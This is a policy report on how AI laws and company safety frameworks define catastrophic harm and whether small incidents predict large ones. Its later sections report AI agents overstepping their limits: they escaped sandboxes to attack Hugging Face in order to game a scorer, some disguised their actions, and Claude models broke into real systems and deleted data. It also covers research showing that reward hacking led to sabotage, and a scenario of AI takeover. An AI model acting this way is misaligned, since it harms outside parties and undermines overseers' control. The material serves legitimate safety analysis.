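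Questions like those on the x-risk sheet can still be useful to researchers. In writing down how their project could prevent a disaster, they may notice that the link is weak, or that the project could speed up something dangerous. The answers become less trustworthy once funding depends on them, because applicants then have a reason to hide the doubts that belong in their answer to question 15.

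Funders can reduce this problem by explaining more themselves, as Coefficient Giving did when it listed 21 technical areas and its reasons for choosing them. Its governance call left more to applicants, who had to explain how their work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The funder told them that knowing the thinking behind its grants would probably improve their chances, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Applicants who found that thinking unconvincing could still learn it well enough to write the explanation.

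## Severity thresholds in laws and company rules

Lawmakers have to define catastrophic harm in advance, whereas funders can judge each applicant's scenario individually. Company lawyers, regulators and judges then have to interpret the legal definition. Most American laws and bills on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) set the threshold as a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage. AI companies also set thresholds in their own safety policies, some with numbers and some without.

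### Six legal definitions

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter law from the same senator (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026.

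In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the three state laws. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers much more than any of these, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with it.

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The casualty range for Illinois comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, which gives that range for current American bills as a group.

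| Law or draft | Number | What counts towards it | Listed pathways | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", or $500 million | Casualties; damage | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a lightly supervised model; other harms as grave | No |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries; property damaged or lost | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Yes |
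| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | A line between 50 and 100 people, or $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries; property damage | Close to SB 53 | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | Close to the state laws | Deaths and serious injuries; property damage | Close to the state laws | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | None | Serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No |

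California and New York count serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people but killed nobody would meet their casualty threshold. Their thresholds imply that one casualty is equivalent to $20 million in damage. The equivalent figure in the US military's safety standard is $10 million, but it covers only deaths and permanent total disabilities.

The casualty thresholds fell during legislative negotiations. In a July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly (2025), the threshold was more than 100 deaths. By the time of a later analysis, it was 50 deaths or serious injuries. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

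A lower threshold doesn't always make a law broader, however. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's amendment also added the single-incident wording. Suppose a model carries out 30 attacks in six months, each killing five people. The 150 deaths could have met New York's original threshold of 100, but each attack's five deaths fall far below the new threshold of 50.

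The EU's AI Act has no casualty threshold. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic risks", which can include damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure, and regulators can designate smaller models individually. The hiring tool from the beginning of this report falls under another part of the Act, which lists recruitment software among high-risk uses of AI, so regulators can address biased hiring without having to classify it as a catastrophe.

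### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which dangers the plan must cover.

The law's definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a risk can qualify before anyone has died. But the law sets no minimum probability. Each developer has to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is material, and two honest companies could decide differently.

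The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Storage matters because someone might steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The definition excludes a small specialised model even if it runs a national power grid.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a fairly broad test of causation. A terrorist who releases a pathogen directly causes the deaths, but a model that helped design the pathogen could still have contributed materially.

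The harm must also involve more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property. Property can be intangible, so stolen data or trade secrets may count. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares. Neither law counts lost jobs, lost votes or wrongful arrests toward these thresholds.

The harm must arise "from a single incident", a term the definition doesn't explain. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum both take this condition to cover deaths as well as property damage. That fits the rest of the law better than the narrower reading, which a lawyer could argue from the word order, that the condition applies only to property damage. The list of pathways is attached to the same phrase, so under the narrower reading it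 would also apply only to property damage, and any material contribution to 51 deaths would count, whatever the pathway.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
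- evading the control of its developer or user.

The first pathway covers help given to a criminal only if it involves weapons, and the second covers cyberattacks only if no person meaningfully oversees the model. If a hacker uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital network and checks each step, neither pathway seems to apply, however many patients die. A prosecutor might argue that a criminal's supervision isn't the kind of oversight the legislature had in mind, and a court would have to decide.

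Finally, the law excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. It also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, an exception that would cover most military use. Google DeepMind's safety plan, by contrast, lists military use as one of two areas where even an honest mistake might do severe harm.

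### Four invented cases

Suppose the model in each of these cases is large enough for SB 53 to apply. An AI agent attacks a hospital network with nobody supervising it, and 12 patients die. Another agent breaks into 40 firms and steals $800 million in all. An agent running a power grid misjudges a heatwave, and the blackout kills 60 people. A health chatbot's bad advice contributes to 200 deaths over a year.

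| Case | Above the number? | Single incident? | Listed pathway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, 12 deaths | No | Yes | Yes |
| $800 million from 40 firms | No | Uncertain | Yes |
| Grid agent's mistake, 60 deaths | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bad advice, 200 deaths in a year | Yes | No | No |

None of the four harms meets the definition. The hospital attack falls short only on the number of people killed or seriously injured. It could qualify if 39 patients were seriously injured in addition to the 12 who died, bringing the total to 51. The developer also can't rely on the actual toll alone, because the definition concerns risk. If the same attack could easily have killed 60 people, it is evidence of a danger that the company's plan should have covered.

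The thefts average $20 million per firm, and even their total is $200 million below the threshold. If the agent had instead stolen the same amount from each of 60 firms, the total would be $1.2 billion, and the result would depend on what counts as one incident. If the agent used one software flaw to enter all 60 firms on the same night, a court could well call that a single incident. If it broke into them over three months, improving its methods as it went, the company's lawyers would argue that there were 60 incidents. SB 1047 would have been easier to apply here because its threshold was $500 million and it expressly included a series of attacks on critical infrastructure.

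The grid case is different because it would fall outside the definition however many people died. The agent did its job badly, but it didn't help with a weapon, attack anybody's computers or evade control. An honest mistake isn't murder, and the definition doesn't list manslaughter. The law's opening findings mention "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but the definition includes only malfunctions that resemble a crime or an escape.

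Small changes to the facts could alter this result. If operators had ordered the agent to stop and it had found a way to continue, it would have evaded control. If it had known that people would die and carried on, its conduct might resemble murder, which under California law can include killing with conscious disregard for life. Applying that idea to software would be new, though. SB 1047 included crimes of gross negligence and other harms of comparable gravity, so California's attorney general could at least have argued that the bill covered the original mistake.

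State law excludes the chatbot for two reasons: its harm doesn't come from a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't one of the listed pathways to harm. Deleting the single-incident clause therefore wouldn't be enough to include it. The Great American AI Act draft has no such clause, but it would still exclude the chatbot if its pathways match those in state law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison suggests. Deleting the clause would make a difference for an agent that escaped its developer and killed one or two people at a time for a year.

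The EU's AI Act would treat the last two cases differently. Under the Act, a malfunction can be a "serious incident" if it leads to one death or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### A lower bar for reporting

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and some of these have a much lower threshold. A developer that loses control of a frontier model has 15 days to report it if one person is injured as a result. The theft of model weights is also reportable if it leads to an injury. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

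The hospital attack would therefore be reportable if the agent had escaped its developer's control. The grid mistake probably wouldn't be, since the operators could have switched the agent off at any time, and the chatbot was never out of control either.

The law uses a different scope again for whistleblowers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but applies them to any foundation model a frontier developer has, including models below the computing threshold. An employee's concern about one of these models could involve a "catastrophic risk" under the labour code even if the company's published plan doesn't have to address that risk.

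New York has almost identical categories but gives developers 72 hours to report. The federal discussion draft widened its reporting rule by dropping the requirement of actual harm, but it also left out deception by a model.

This weakens the complaint that American law ignores harms with fewer than 51 casualties. California's lawmakers were willing to require reports of even a single injury when a model had escaped control, but they were less willing to do so when the model was working as its users expected.

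### Company rules

AI companies began publishing safety policies before most of these laws existed. They revise their policies often, so the table gives a date for each version.

| Company and version | Stated severity | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, given as examples | Misuse, such as help with weapons; models acting autonomously |
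| Meta, February 2025 | "Catastrophic", with no figure | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion, for malicious use | Weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure; loss of control |
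| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe", with no figure | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |

A company can't count the deaths a model will cause before releasing it, so it has to base its severity threshold on something it can test. In the 2025 versions of its policy, Anthropic required stronger safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. It chose that ability because of the number of people such weapons could kill.

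OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework included a condition that works similarly to California's single-incident clause, though none of these policies copied the clause itself. OpenAI tracked a danger only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without the model, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that built up slowly and that people could still correct would not qualify.

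Meta's framework, by contrast, counted widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome. Each victim might lose only a few thousand dollars, so a rule applied to each scam separately would miss the total damage.

SB 53 now limits how much these differences matter. The law lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds, but those thresholds have to address catastrophic risk as California defines it. An attack that killed 500 people would fall short of OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, even though the death toll would be nearly ten times California's minimum. OpenAI can keep using its definition for other purposes, but its published plan must cover attacks of that size.

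### OpenAI drops persuasion

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. The company tested how well its models could change people's beliefs and rated each model from low to critical. It could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI found that text from GPT-4o had barely crossed into medium risk.

The April 2025 version removed the persuasion category because OpenAI decided it didn't meet the new conditions. OpenAI said it would instead manage the problem through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations to find and stop influence operations.

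The company kept working on persuasion but changed when it would act. Under the old framework, a dangerous test result could delay a release. The replacements mostly govern how people use a model already on sale, and an investigation can start only after someone has begun to misuse it.

OpenAI had an understandable reason. Testing whether a chatbot can swing an election is much harder than testing whether it can explain a step in making a toxin, and many other things influence voters. A severity threshold based on deaths also works badly for persuasion. If a model persuaded 1% of a million voters to change sides, those 10,000 votes could decide a close election without anyone dying.

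The severity threshold didn't force OpenAI to leave out manipulation. Five months after that decision, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, which is also limited to severe harm. DeepMind's category covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, badly enough to cause harm on a severe scale. The EU's Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation as well. The two companies reached different decisions mostly because OpenAI set extra conditions on how the harm must happen.

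### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes a definition that matches California's almost word for word, including the single-incident clause.

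According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would have to assess a model before it could be blocked. The developer could pay them as long as they stayed independent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model. Commerce would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

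Anthropic had argued for some power of this kind since June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against misuse of that power. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave similar reasons for the draft in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said that stopping a model was a substantial power and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used it.

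Cimino pointed out that the threshold figures came from California law and wouldn't free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. But he thought it was probably time to look at them again.

The defence is accurate about where the figures came from, but California uses them for a different purpose. California requires a company to describe any risk above the line in a plan. Under the draft, the government can stop a model only if it proves that the risk is above the line. If a company is wrongly required to write about a risk, it loses some staff time. If a judge wrongly allows a dangerous model, people may die, and if a judge wrongly blocks a safe one, the company may lose a lot of money. So the same number could be too high for one of these decisions and reasonable for another.

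Suppose evaluators find that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and they estimate a 2% chance that somebody will kill 1,000 people this way within a year. The possible toll is 20 times the 50-person threshold, and the expected loss is 20 deaths. But a judge could decide that the danger isn't imminent because nobody has started making the pathogen. The developer could also argue that a better filter was an alternative to blocking the model. Cutting the threshold to ten people wouldn't help the government in this case, because the conditions about imminence and alternatives matter more than the number.

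Critics focused on the court process as well as the figures. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators, who could certify themselves, to compete by offering the least bothersome audits.

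Cimino compared the process to how courts already handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. Mowshowitz would have the government take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. That is safer if the government is usually right, but it gives a hostile administration an easy way to punish a company.

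Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. Quartz reported in June that the government moved to put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The risk of abuse is a reason to involve a judge, but it isn't obviously a reason to tell the judge to weigh only one side's losses.

### What the draft would do to state law

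The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would leave in place child-safety laws, whistleblower laws and the ordinary liability rules that let injured people sue. But Hashim reports that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, even though its stated purpose was to create a power to do so.

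The strongest objection to the draft is that its new federal power to suspend models might replace existing powers, and this has little to do with where the severity threshold is set. A power that officials can rarely use is still an improvement if they keep every other power, but it may be a step backwards if it replaces them. TechSpot reports that no other federal department or agency could suspend a model under the draft, while Cimino said the new power wouldn't replace export controls or other national security authorities. In June 2026, the government had used export controls to stop people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models. Lawyers would want the bill to make clear whether the government could do so again.

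Anthropic had argued in June that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. Hashim's comparison suggests that Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft fell short of that standard in some respects. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced afterward in July, would at least license the evaluators. Anthropic's proposal was stronger on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research, but it gave Commerce no way to set standards as the technology changed.

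*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes how the backlash put the company on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would change the draft. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

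### Why lawmakers set the line high

Supporters of SB 53 stressed that it would affect few companies. They said in a California Legislature analysis that it applied only to those spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models. The law's findings also mention sparing smaller firms.

That is a good reason for the computing and revenue thresholds, which decide which companies the law covers, but a much weaker one for the severity threshold. If California lowered that threshold from 50 casualties to ten, the law would cover the same companies, but they would have more dangers to assess.

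This could still be a serious burden. People use general-purpose models for medicine, driving directions, cooking and nearly everything else, so a developer with a hundred million users can be fairly sure that its model will contribute to a death somewhere. If the developer had to plan for every way this might happen, the few pages about bioweapons could get lost among thousands about falls and allergic reactions. A regulator with a small staff would have the same difficulty. A severity threshold is a crude way to keep attention on the worst dangers, but it takes little effort to apply, and companies can use it before they have any data.

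Another reason to set a high threshold is that it makes agreement possible. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, partly because shared disclosure requirements would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those closer to what companies already did became law.

The history of the thresholds doesn't fit this explanation very well. SB 1047 also had a high severity threshold, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 mainly changed what companies had to do. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have put duties on auditors and providers of computing power. SB 53 dropped the shutdown rule and applies only to developers. Its casualty threshold was halved before it passed, and New York halved its own when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. The dollar threshold doubled from SB 1047 to SB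 53, so severity thresholds may have helped a little, but light duties seem to have mattered more.

A law with a high severity threshold can also be a first step toward later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for them. It also recommends making sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials can learn only from incidents that somebody reports, though how much they can learn about large incidents from small ones is a separate question.

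### Who deals with the rest

Goodwin's lawyers describe SB 53 as aimed at catastrophe rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Other laws cover some of those problems. A rejected applicant may have a claim under discrimination law, and the families of the 60 people who died in the blackout could sue for negligence. New York's RAISE Act explicitly adds its duties to any others a company has, so the company can't use the Act to escape those other duties.

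Still, those families would be worse off than if the agent had meant to cause the blackout. A developer has to assess and document the risk that its model will attack a power grid without supervision, but not the risk that it will run the grid badly. After an attack, the families' lawyers could ask whether the company had followed its own published plan. If the model had just run the grid badly, they might find that nobody at the company had ever written about the danger. A lawsuit also comes only after a blackout, whereas a safety plan is meant to prevent one.

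The larger problem arises when a federal law with a high threshold overrides state laws that have none. The Great American AI Act draft would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and general laws would continue to apply. A state could therefore require an employer to audit its hiring tool. But if it required the developer to test a model for bias against foreign names before release, the developer could argue that the requirement regulated development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to be hard to distinguish regulation of development from regulation of sale and use.

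If the developer won, neither level of government would require the test, because the federal definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't cover hiring bias and the state would have lost the power to impose its own rule. Congress could avoid this by limiting the override to the risks the federal law regulates, so that a federal law about risks to more than 50 people would displace only state laws about those same risks.

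## Do small failures warn of large ones?

A severity threshold excludes evidence that could help prevent a catastrophe if catastrophes have the same causes as minor failures, but it saves a lot of useless work if the causes are different.

Suppose AI systems run the electricity grids of 50 cities. If small and large failures share causes, the cities with the most ten-minute outages should later have the most long blackouts, and engineers who fix the causes of the short outages should prevent some of the long ones too. If the causes are separate, a city's record of short outages would not help predict its risk of a long blackout, and fixing their causes would leave that risk unchanged. In that case, investigators of a long blackout would usually find no earlier, smaller failure like it.

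Each hypothesis could be right about different failures. A brief power cut caused by a squirrel is probably no warning of a larger failure, but one that happens because the controller relied on an old maintenance record could be a serious warning. Some disasters may have no smaller version, if they need several faults to combine in the way Perrow described.

### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published a theory based on about 50,000 workplace incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody, and drew the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many companies inferred that cutting minor injuries would also reduce deaths. Nobody can check the ratio now because the original data are not available.

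In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) tested the idea on 27,446 American mines. Mines must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and explosions, even if nobody gets hurt. Using data from 2000 to 2012, they compared each mine's record in one year with whether anybody died there the next year. The last column of the table adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other kinds of incident.

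| Each additional event in one year | Change in the odds of a death the next year | Change after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 37% higher |
| Injury with days lost or restricted | 10% higher | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | 19% higher | No clear effect |
| Near miss (reportable event, no injury) | 8% higher | 2% higher |

Once the controls were added, near misses still predicted deaths but ordinary injuries didn't. Each near miss has a small effect, and it takes about 16 to raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury does. Yorio and Moore suggest that near misses, though they hurt nobody, were a better warning than ordinary injuries because about three-quarters of them were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. These could easily have killed someone standing underneath, whereas most sprains could never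 have been fatal.

The result depends partly on how the study classified injuries. When it grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted, those with more than 100 had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, after allowing for hours worked. The study didn't check whether the deaths and the earlier incidents had the same causes. It also counted a year with one death the same as a year with a disaster that killed dozens, so it can't show whether near misses predict the worst disasters.

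In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) found no link between injury rates and deaths at ten construction organisations. They used the standard American injury rate, which counts a cut finger that needs four stitches the same as a death and leaves out near misses. They concluded that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. But they also found that 96–98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and a measure that noisy could hide a real link. The study is therefore better evidence against using the injury rate than against the idea that injuries and deaths share causes.

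Believing in Heinrich's triangle can be dangerous. In the late 1980s, Taubitz, then global safety director at General Motors, and colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. Taubitz said in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the model made it much harder to convince senior managers of this, because they thought deaths would disappear if minor injuries fell almost to zero.

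### Near misses in the air

Aviation has some of the best records of small failures, and they too show that a simple count can mislead. Barnett (1997) found that accidents and incidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell by two-thirds. Among major US airlines between 1990 and early 1996, those with more incidents had a slightly lower death risk (a correlation of −0.10). Counting only serious accidents strengthened the negative correlation to −0.34. Fatal crashes are so rare that chance could explain much of this pattern, and more careful airlines may report more incidents.

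One kind of near miss can be much more informative. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Michigan Public (2025) reported that there were 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, out of 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of them, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

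These near misses and the disaster had the same basic cause, which was that helicopter routes crossed the paths of landing airplanes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the Federal Aviation Administration had the data but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. Controllers and helicopter operators had also raised concerns. The warning is easier to see now than it was in 2024. We would need the same figures for airports that never had a collision to know how good a predictor it was.

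People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes research by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who define near misses as outcomes that would have been worse without good luck. They warn that managers can become complacent, settling into their routines and looking less hard for improvements. For example, a controller who has seen 84 aircraft pass safely may conclude that the 85th will too.

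### Why the largest losses are hard to see coming

Even if small and large failures share causes, the small ones may be poor evidence of how bad the worst could be. Adult height varies within a narrow range, so anyone who has measured a thousand adults can be confident that the next one won't be ten times as tall. But losses from wars and pandemics are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total.

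Suppose that AI incidents follow a pattern in which those ten times as deadly are ten times as rare:

| Deaths in one incident | How often it happens | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times a year | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 times a year | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 times a year | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Once a year | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Once in 10 years | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | Once in 100 years | 1,000 |
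| 1 million | Once in 1,000 years | 1,000 |
| 10 million | Once in 10,000 years | 1,000 |

The average is 8,000 deaths a year. In a second hypothetical world with the same small incidents, no incident can kill more than 1,000 people, and the average is only 4,000. After five years, officials in either world would have records of about 5,555 incidents. In the first world, there is a 57% chance that none of these would have killed more than 1,000 people, in which case the officials could not tell from their records which world they were in.

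This supports the defenders of a threshold in one respect, since counting thousands of minor incidents is a poor way to estimate the largest. But if one fault caused a tenth of the incidents in every row, fixing it would save an average of 800 lives a year in the first world, half of them in disasters larger than any on record. Engineers would almost certainly discover that fault by studying small incidents. They would learn more from asking what stopped each incident from getting worse than from counting them.

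### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research.

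Many of the agents had received impossible exercises by mistake. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale.

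The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

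Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually disclosed four incidents. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
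| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic called the three incidents it knew about closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after a longer investigation found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. It eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

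Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack were also wrong about the motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described OpenAI's initial report that the agents were trying to steal solutions. A brief entry in an incident database would have recorded the wrong cause in both cases.

### Near misses for what?

The companies reported harm to computer systems and data, but no deaths or injuries. A threshold based on deaths would therefore exclude all of these incidents. Whether excluding them would be a mistake depends on how close they came to causing far worse harm.

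These incidents look like near misses for a larger cyberattack. If the package Mythos 5 published had been more popular, it might have reached thousands of systems instead of 15. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from points in its transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped in the original run only by luck.

Some security experts saw a more ordinary problem. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that both companies' disclosures were mostly about containment. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted an analyst who thought it was unclear whether models were escaping on their own. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But poor isolation doesn't explain why the models used the access it left open, and the same behaviour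 could matter more in a system that needs internet access to do its job.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, went much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The cheating that people knew about six months earlier typically involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer file. Compared with that, the attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruiting newer models and weakening the company's security. As people handed over more work, the agents could gain control of the company and perhaps, later, of governments that depended on its systems.

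The 50% figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score. To take over a company, they would also have needed a reason to keep going after the exercise and a way to stay hidden from people for months. "Near miss" is too strong, because much more than luck prevented that outcome. But the agents did show some of the abilities a takeover would require, especially large-scale cooperation, so the incident may have been an early step towards one.

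Small failures can also be easy to underestimate. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both problems in its models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for price-fixing in a business exercise. These failures were of the same kind as the later ones, but neither they nor Anthropic's tests before release showed how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

### Do narrow faults spread?

Experiments can test for shared causes more directly by creating a small fault and looking for larger ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in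 the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

This is striking evidence that a narrow fault can spread. But the rate was lower on a wider range of questions, and a model that talks about enslaving people may not try to do it. Also, few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of examples of bad code.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to normal conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help write code for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it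 worked as an agent.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated nearly all the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. So the same number of small failures can come with very different risks, depending on what the model has learned from them. The researchers had made cheating easier to discover than normal and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to broader misbehaviour, but not how often.

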